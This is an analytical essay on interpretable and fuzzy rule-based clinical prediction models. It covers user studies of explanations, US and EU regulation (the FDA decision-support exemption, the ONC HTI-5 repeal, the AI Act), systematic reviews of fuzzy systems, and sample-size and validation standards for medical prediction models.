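The main safety argument for readable rules is that people can spot a bad one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, with the weight of each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

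People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it, but they were not noticeably better at deciding when to follow it. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, they were *less* likely to correct it than people who could not see the formula. The researchers suspected information overload, with the numbers drawing attention away from the apartment itself.

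These participants were not property experts, and their mistakes harmed no one. A trial with clinicians came closer to practice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to identify the causes of acute breathing failure in written patient cases. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone and by 4.4 when shown with an explanation.

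The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models' predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may not have helped.

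The explanations in this trial were highlighted areas on chest X-rays. A written rule might have worked better, since many doctors would object to "IF age is 80 or over, THEN pneumonia" if they saw it in print. But people in the apartment experiments could see the formula and still missed the error. Neither study tested fuzzy rules, rule lists or point scores with clinicians, so the strongest evidence that readable rules help people catch mistakes is still the asthma rule, which researchers and doctors questioned before anyone used it on patients. They had much more time to question it than a doctor with a patient waiting would have.

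### The US test of independent review

US law nevertheless relies partly on the doctor with the patient waiting. Under an exemption that Congress passed in 2016, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
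- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions, and Covington summarized the revised guidance. For the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the program's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. The program should also identify relevant patient information that is missing.

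Readable rules help a developer meet this condition because the developer can show the logic itself. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands would have largely met it. The headache program would have more trouble, since its button displays the official criteria and not the softened ones it applies. Readable rules are not strictly necessary, though, because the FDA accepts a description of the method, even when that method is machine learning. A developer can therefore try to meet the condition with a model that no one can follow step by step.

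Readable rules are not sufficient for the exemption either. The brain tumour classifier analyses images, so it would be a device even if a radiologist knew all 18 of its rules. The seizure score could qualify if a specialist reads the EEG and enters the findings, but not if software reads the EEG. A symptom checker for patients does not qualify because its users are not health professionals. The FDA also considers that professionals making urgent decisions have too little time to review the basis of the advice, so the exemption is hard to obtain for a sepsis alarm.

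The FDA is right about urgent decisions, but the experiments raise a doubt about non-urgent ones too. The legal condition is that a professional can review the reasons. Developers do not have to show that professionals do so, or that they find errors when they look. A rule base with the preeclampsia classifier's odd exception for thin young women could meet this condition if the software displayed the rule and explained how it combined with the others.

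### The end of the 31 disclosures

Another US rule was aimed at companies that sell electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. These include who built it and who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

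This duty did not depend on readability. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a tool counted as predictive if it estimated a value from relationships "learned" from training data. The seven-line stroke list would have needed the same 31 facts as a neural network. MYCIN's rules would have fallen outside the definition because experts wrote them.

ONC ended both duties in its HTI-5 rule, released on October 26, 2026 and effective December 28. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), the text of the final rule, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, including the one on decision support. The estimated $1.55 billion saving is for the whole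 rule, not the 31 disclosures alone. ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria, and it dropped most of the additional cuts but kept the change to decision support.

ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, gave the fullest reasons in its proposal. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and the office knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at any of it. An earlier analysis had predicted that better sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but the office had found no sign of these savings. Developers also complained that the duty applied to certified record software but not to many other companies selling similar AI. The office also wanted to comply with a 2025 presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

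The complaint about uneven treatment is fair. Extending the duty would also have answered it, but the office acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to do so. The claim that nobody benefits from the disclosures has weaker support. The disclosures first became available at the beginning of 2025 and the proposal appeared on December 29 that year, so there was less than a year for public evidence of benefit to emerge. The reports about clinicians also came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosures.

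Bedside clinicians were also probably the wrong people to count. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This fits what the Dutch nurses said about reading rules in meetings. A purchasing committee might read the list of facts only once, before signing a contract, but that could keep a bad tool out of the hospital.

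HTI-5 benefits readable rules only relative to black boxes. Hospitals can still inspect the thresholds in a readable rule base without the developer's help, but they now have less information about any black box they buy. The rules cannot replace the missing facts, however. The six preeclampsia rules don't show where the women came from, which a reader needs to know to see why the exception for thin young women is suspect. The description of the training data would have included this. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, for both rules and black boxes.

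### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not exempt readable models, but some rule-based systems may fall outside its definition of AI. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and this exclusion might cover MONI. However, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, because they draw conclusions from the knowledge that experts put into them. On that reading, the Act would apply to MYCIN. It clearly applies to rules learned from patient records, even if there are only a few of them.

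Under the Act as adopted, AI that is itself a medical device is "high-risk" if an independent body has to assess it before sale. European device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document the training data, keep logs and state how accurate it is. Users must be able to interpret the output, and the people overseeing the system must be able to override it. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

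These duties were originally set to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest.

A readable rule base makes some of this work easier. It fully describes the system's logic, and an overseer who can see which rule fired has a concrete reason to accept or override the result. But the Act does not require an interpretable model, and a developer may try to meet the same duties with good instructions and post hoc explanations. A system with six rules also needs documents on data and accuracy as much as a neural network does.

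The advantage may be greatest where patients can demand an explanation. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage, contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The right does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a hospital used a crisp rule list for triage, staff could answer a request by showing the patient the one rule that applied. With overlapping fuzzy rules, they would also have to show the firing strengths and how the program combined them.

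## How large the studies are and what a small sample can show

The US disclosures and the EU's AI Act both cover a system's accuracy, but a figure such as 90% means little without the number of patients tested. MYCIN's best-known test used only ten patients, and the wrist injury network's used eight. Two systematic reviews published in 2026 help show whether such small samples are typical.

### Fifty-five neuro-fuzzy studies

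In *Neuro-fuzzy systems in internet of medical things*, Chilipa and Nyirenda (2026) reviewed neuro-fuzzy systems for connected health, meaning care that uses wearable sensors, remote monitoring or networked devices. They searched six publishers' websites for journal articles from January 2020 to July 2025. They found 188 records, read 59 in full and kept 55. One reviewer screened and scored the articles, and the other checked the decisions.

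Almost all the systems either predicted a disease or event (29) or detected one (24). The researchers had mostly tested them on old records, public data or simulations, or had built only a prototype. In 34 of the 55 articles (61.8%), they did not state where the program would run, such as on a hospital server, in the cloud or on a device worn by the patient. They reported how long a calculation took in only six articles, and in none did they report how much memory or energy it needed. A team that had installed its system in a hospital would know where it ran and would probably mention it, but the omissions don't prove that no hospital used the systems.

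Accuracy was by far the most common measure, reported in 47 articles. Only 21 reported sensitivity, so for most of these systems a doctor could not find out what share of sick patients the program would miss. Only 17 reported specificity and four an AUC. Chilipa and Nyirenda did not count how many reported calibration.

The review's main tables don't include patient numbers or a count of external validations, and details of each study are in a supplement. Chilipa and Nyirenda scored each study's dataset and rated 21 studies as high quality overall, but their scoring guide doesn't define how many patients are enough, and an established public benchmark can get full marks. They also searched publishers' websites instead of PubMed, the main index of medical journals, so they could easily have missed a trial in a journal such as *JAMA* or the *BMJ*.

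### Fourteen comparisons with other models

The second review, *Fuzzy Logic Approaches for Causal Inference in Health Care* (Jamett, Melendez and colleagues, 2026), looked instead for studies that used fuzzy methods to investigate causes, for example what would happen to patients if their treatment changed. The team searched six databases for studies from 2014 to 2025 and found 621 records. They removed duplicates and clearly irrelevant records, and two reviewers independently screened the remaining 225, with 94% agreement. The review included 37 studies.

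Only two of the 37 studies in the review used a method that the reviewers accepted as formal causal inference, and neither estimated the effect of a treatment on patients. One compared countries with high and low rates of HIV, and the other ranked hazards in building maintenance. In 29 studies, the researchers mainly predicted outcomes or looked for associations. The review is therefore more useful as a sample of fuzzy prediction studies than as a guide to causes.

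Jamett and colleagues report study size only in bands. Thirteen studies had at least 1,000 records, ten had 100 to 999, and ten had fewer than 100. They considered size not applicable to four studies. Some records describe countries or areas rather than patients. Two of the 13 large studies compared countries, and several others mapped the risk of malaria, dengue or leishmaniasis by area.

In 14 studies, the researchers compared a fuzzy method directly with another method. Eight of these comparisons come with figures for both sides:

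| Task | Records | Fuzzy model | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease risk | not given | 85.9% | expert weighting without fuzzy sets, 77.3% | +8.6 points |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 100–999 | 84.2% | rules from rough sets, 77.3% | +6.9 points |
| Gastric cancer | 100–999 | 95.8% | neural network, 90.5% | +5.3 points |
| Lung cancer | 1,000 or more | 94.6% | another fuzzy model, 92.6% | +2.0 points |
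| Breast cancer risk | under 100 | 94.3% | another fuzzy model, 92.6% | +1.7 points |
| Acute kidney injury | 1,000 or more | AUC 0.95 | logistic regression, 0.95 | none |
| Side effects of radiotherapy | under 100 | 81% | naive Bayes, 84% | −3 points |
| COVID-19 and dengue | 1,000 or more | AUC 0.89 | random forest, 0.98 | −0.09 |

Jamett and colleagues count five wins for fuzzy models, three roughly equal results and six comparisons with too little detail to judge. The wins are the first five rows of the table. Only two of them, for gastric cancer and diabetic retinopathy, were over a non-fuzzy method that learns from data. For lung and breast cancer, the fuzzy model beat another fuzzy model, and for heart disease it beat a method of combining experts' opinions. The breast cancer data were also synthetic and had fewer than 100 records, so the 1.7-point lead amounts to fewer than two cases.

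The reviewers were also generous about the losses. They describe the radiotherapy result as similar accuracy. They put the random forest comparison among those with too little detail, although it shows a large AUC gap of 0.09 and the other five comparisons in that group have no usable figure for a rival. Several percentages also appear as AUCs in the table of study characteristics but as accuracies in the table of comparisons, so individual numbers are best checked against the original studies.

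In the two comparisons with a non-fuzzy model on at least 1,000 records, the fuzzy model tied once and lost once. Two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, but neither suggests that fuzzy models gain an advantage with more data. Jamett and colleagues write that most studies relied on internal validation, simple baselines or structures defined by experts, but the review does not list which studies were externally validated.

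### Nine patients out of ten

Suppose a system finds 90% of the patients who have a condition. How close that is to its true sensitivity depends on how many such patients the researchers tested:

| Patients with the condition | Found | 95% interval | A test of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% | thyroid nodules (about 9 cancers) |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | probable migraine in the headache clinic (62) |
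| 500 | 450 | 87–92% | seizure score at other hospitals (about 460) |

These intervals come from Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small groups. With ten patients, the same result is consistent with a system that misses two in five cases and with one that misses one in fifty. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

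If only ten of the 1,000 people in a study are ill, its interval for sensitivity is as wide as the one in the first row of the table, even if its specificity is precise. The intervals also account only for chance. If all 500 patients came from one specialist clinic, the narrow interval describes only how the system performs in that clinic.

Comparing two systems takes even more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a true sensitivity of 90% and one of 85%, researchers would need about 680 patients with the condition for each system. Running both systems on the same patients can reduce that number, because the systems will agree on most patients. Even so, a lead of two or three points in a study of a few hundred people is weak evidence that one system is better.

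### Overfitting and the best of several runs

Wide intervals leave a result uncertain in both directions, whereas overfitting makes it look too good. An overfitted model looks excellent on the patients used to build it. In *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain that its predictions are too extreme for new patients, too close to 1 for people with an above-average risk and too close to 0 for people with a below-average risk.

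Statisticians try to correct this with shrinkage, which pulls extreme predictions back towards the average. But they have to use the same small sample to estimate how much shrinkage is needed. If that sample happens to make the model look very good, the estimate is usually too low, so the correction tends to fail when it is most needed.

Many teams with little data set part of it aside for testing. Riley and colleagues advise against this because it leaves fewer patients to learn from and makes the test too small to be informative. The wrist study set aside a fifth of its 40 children, and its AUC then depended on 15 pairs of patients. Riley and colleagues recommend building the model on all the patients and using a method such as bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, researchers draw many random samples from their own patients, allowing repeats, and build a new model from each. They measure how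 much worse each model does on the original group than on its own sample, then subtract the average drop from the performance they first observed. They have to repeat every step of model building for each sample, including the choice of variables.

Picking the best of several runs inflates results even if no single run is overfitted. Suppose ten models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a team tests each one on a different group of 50 patients. The best score will average about 88%, or about 83% with 500 patients per group. If all ten models are tested on the same 50 patients, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still matter in a search as large as the one for the preeclampsia rules.

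The remedy is to choose the model on one group of patients and test it once on another. A team that reports "validation" may not have done this, because the term has two meanings. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) notes that in medicine, validation data usually means patients kept for the final test, while in computer science it usually means data for tuning the model. An engineer's "validation accuracy" may therefore be the score used to choose which model to publish.

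### The same patients again and again

Chilipa and Nyirenda found that many teams used public collections such as the UCI repository, Kaggle and PhysioNet. Three small files are especially popular for testing medical classifiers:

| File | Records | With the condition | Expected in a test set of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 268 | 54 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 139 | 28 |
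| Wisconsin breast cancer (diagnostic) | 569 | 212 | 42 |

Public files let researchers compare methods on equal terms and check each other's work. They are also free and involve no wait for an ethics committee. But if a hundred teams each try several models on the Cleveland file, the highest published accuracy is the best of several hundred attempts on the same 303 people. This can happen without any team doing anything wrong. Later teams also know which methods and settings did well on the file, so even the records they set aside for testing are no longer entirely new.

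The patients in these files are also unusual. The Pima file contains only women of Pima heritage living near Phoenix, Arizona. The people in the Cleveland file had been referred for an X-ray of their heart arteries, which is why nearly half had heart disease. A program that does well on these files may do much worse in a general practice, where most people with chest pain have healthy arteries.

In the Pima file, 374 of the 768 insulin values are 0, which stands for a missing measurement. A learning program that treats these zeros as real measurements may produce a rule that appears to be about very low insulin but actually reflects which patients had the test.

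A method that reaches 97% accuracy on the Wisconsin dataset has little room to improve. KANFIS probably classified only two more records correctly than a version of ANFIS did. Doctors would learn more from results on new data from one ordinary hospital than from a gain of another percentage point on this dataset.

### How many patients a model needs

For decades, researchers followed a rule of thumb that a model needs ten patients with the condition for every variable. Riley and colleagues consider this too simple. The number of parameters, the coefficients that the program has to estimate, matters instead, and one variable can need several. A tumour grade with three levels, for example, needs two. The parameters of every candidate variable count, including variables the researchers later drop, because trying a variable and rejecting it also adds to the risk of being misled by chance.

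Their method replaces the rule with four calculations for a yes-or-no outcome, and the largest answer is the minimum sample. The calculation that limits overfitting is often the most demanding:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)).

P is the number of candidate parameters. The Cox-Snell R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is expected to explain. S is the shrinkage factor, so 0.9 means the model's effects should need to shrink by no more than 10%.

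One study that used the method is *Development and validation of a prognostic model for the early identification of COVID-19 patients at risk of developing common long COVID symptoms*. The researchers had 12 candidate parameters, expected 22% of patients to have the outcome, and assumed an R² of 0.15 and a shrinkage factor of 0.932. This gives

12 / (−0.068 × ln(1 − 0.15 / 0.932)) = 1,006 patients,

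about 222 of them with the outcome. Applying the other three formulas to the same case gives much smaller numbers:

| What the sample has to achieve | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points | 264 |
| Keep the average error in predicted risks to 5 percentage points | 471 |
| Limit the overstatement of the model's fit to 0.05 | 334 |
| Limit overfitting | 1,006 |

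The answer is 18 patients with the outcome per parameter, well above ten. The required ratio can also be lower than ten. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk of adverse pregnancy outcomes* describes a planned model with 118 parameters and an outcome that affects 7.6% of pregnancies. The model needs 12,196 deliveries, or 7.9 cases per parameter, and the researchers have 13,360 deliveries.

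The malnutrition study had far too few children for the number of variables it considered. Its ANFIS model was in effect a linear regression, so the formula gives a fair rough estimate of the sample it needed. The researchers started with 277 variables and trained the model on 142 children. They would have needed about 3,400, even assuming a very optimistic R² of 0.5 and the usual shrinkage factor of 0.9. If they had chosen the final 30 variables without looking at the data, about 370 children would have been enough. A neuro-fuzzy system with several rules also has to fit its membership curves, which the formula does not cover.

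Testing a finished model also takes many patients. The long COVID team calculated that it needed 988 for validation. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, so a claim that a model was "externally validated" is not enough without the sample size.

### What the reporting standards ask for

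Two recent standards apply to any medical prediction model, including one built from fuzzy rules. One of them, TRIPOD+AI, covers what researchers should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items that replace a checklist from 2015. Under item 10, researchers should explain how they arrived at the size of their study and justify that it was sufficient, both for building a model and for testing one. A team can comply by admitting that it used all the records it had and that these were too few, so following TRIPOD+AI makes a study easier to judge but not larger. In one completed copy, *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, the researchers marked the item as only "partially reported".

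PROBAST+AI, a tool from Moons and colleagues, helps readers decide whether to believe a study's results. It has 16 questions about how a team built a model and 18 about how the team tested it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, lists what the analysis questions examine: sample size, validation strategy, missing data, overfitting and data leakage. Leakage means that information from building the model has got into the test. For example, if a program trains on one image from a patient's brain scan and is tested on the next image from the same scan, it may simply recognise the patient.

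Jamett and colleagues applied PROBAST+AI to 17 of their studies. They rated nine at high risk of bias, eight at moderate risk and none at low risk.

Neither standard makes a doctor's ability to understand the rules a condition of good evidence, so a readable model with 40 patients is judged as strictly as an unreadable one would be. This is reasonable because a clear rule can be overfitted as badly as an obscure one.

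### Are these systems confined to small pilots?

Some studies of fuzzy and rule-based systems are large, though critics sometimes dismiss these systems as small pilots. The fuzzy tree for kidney failure used 2,599 patients from 46 centres, and more than a third of the studies in the review by Jamett and colleagues had at least 1,000 records of some kind. The stroke list and the seizure score, which are readable models without fuzzy sets, used even larger samples.

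The statement is false as a claim about the use of fuzzy systems in general, though it is closer to the truth for neuro-fuzzy systems. MONI, for example, was in routine use in Vienna for years. Neither review includes it, because one covers only articles since 2020 and the other only studies with a causal aim. Reviews of journal articles are also a poor way to count working systems, because a hospital can run a rule base for ten years without anyone publishing an article about it.

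The slow work of writing rules by hand is one possible explanation for why so many studies stay small, but it cannot explain small neuro-fuzzy studies, in which a program usually learns or adjusts the rules from data. MYCIN took specialists years of work and went out of date within five years of their stopping. However, hand-written rules don't need training patients, and clinical staff used both MONI and ONCOCIN in their work.

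Studies may also be small because teams often work with a single hospital. The malnutrition and thyroid data each came from one hospital, and both headache tests took place at one clinic. In the review by Jamett and colleagues, seven of the 18 institutional datasets had at least 1,000 records, compared with five of the nine public ones. That difference is far too small to be conclusive, and some institutional datasets came from several hospitals. A single hospital can also supply thousands of records if its data are in good order, so the work of collecting special measurements, such as heat images of wrists, may be what limits study size.

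The third explanation is that journals may accept a new algorithm with high accuracy on a public dataset more readily than a slow study of an old algorithm in new patients. The reviews document part of this pattern, the reliance on public data and on accuracy as a measure. In *Evolution of fuzzy logic in medical applications*, Salvi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) report another sign of it. The 88 papers they selected from 2017 to 2025 (their abstract gives 91) had average accuracies of about 96.5%, across tasks as different as reading brain scans and heart tracings.

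We would expect an average that high if disappointing results went unpublished. Easy datasets and leakage would also produce it, and Salvi and colleagues favoured papers with strong results by requiring strong empirical evidence for inclusion. None of the three reviews tested for publication bias, so its effect is plausible but unproven. One test would be to check whether small studies report higher accuracy than large ones on the same task, as they would if small studies were published only when their results happened to be good.

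### Other models are often poorly tested too

The weaknesses these reviews describe are common in medical prediction. Moons and colleagues write that most published models are of poor quality, including those based on machine learning. Researchers published 381 prognostic models for COVID-19 in the first 15 months of the pandemic. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

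External validation is rare outside fuzzy logic as well. In 2026, reviewers examined 18 studies describing 52 versions of models for diagnosing fatty liver disease in people with type 2 diabetes. They found no clear independent external validation of any version. One team had tested its model on patients from the same hospital, but from an earlier period than the one it used to build the model. The reviewers could not confirm that the two groups contained different people.

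Preeclampsia models have similar gaps. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies did not report how they had prevented leakage, tuned the model or checked calibration. The reviewers thought the newer version would mostly have measured how much information was missing. The six fuzzy rules were at least tested on another 199 women, though it is unclear where that group came from.

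The best studies of black-box models for cancer provide stronger evidence. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, screened 4,023 abstracts and found 56 studies that had both an external validation and some test of clinical usefulness. Most used a type of neural network that processes images. The review also excluded many journals and topics, so the count doesn't show how rare such studies are. Even these relatively good studies had small samples and reported too little about calibration. But their evaluations involved 499 clinicians in total and indicated that clinicians performed better with the software's help. For the fuzzy systems described earlier, the evidence from clinicians comes mainly from 14 health professionals in Bangladesh and five nurses in the Netherlands, and it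 concerns their opinions rather than their decisions.

A doctor comparing a small fuzzy study with a small regression study therefore has no reason to trust the regression more. But the best-tested models of any kind have been through larger studies. Researchers checked the seizure score on 2,111 new patients and the Kidney Failure Risk Equation on more than 27,000. Neither of the two main reviews describes an external test of a fuzzy system on that scale.

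Short rule bases should be easier than most models for outsiders to test. Another hospital could enter the six preeclampsia rules into a spreadsheet and run them on its own records in an afternoon, if the developers explained exactly how the rules combine. Such a test also requires the full rules and membership functions, which the papers on the headache, wrist injury and developmental disability systems do not provide.
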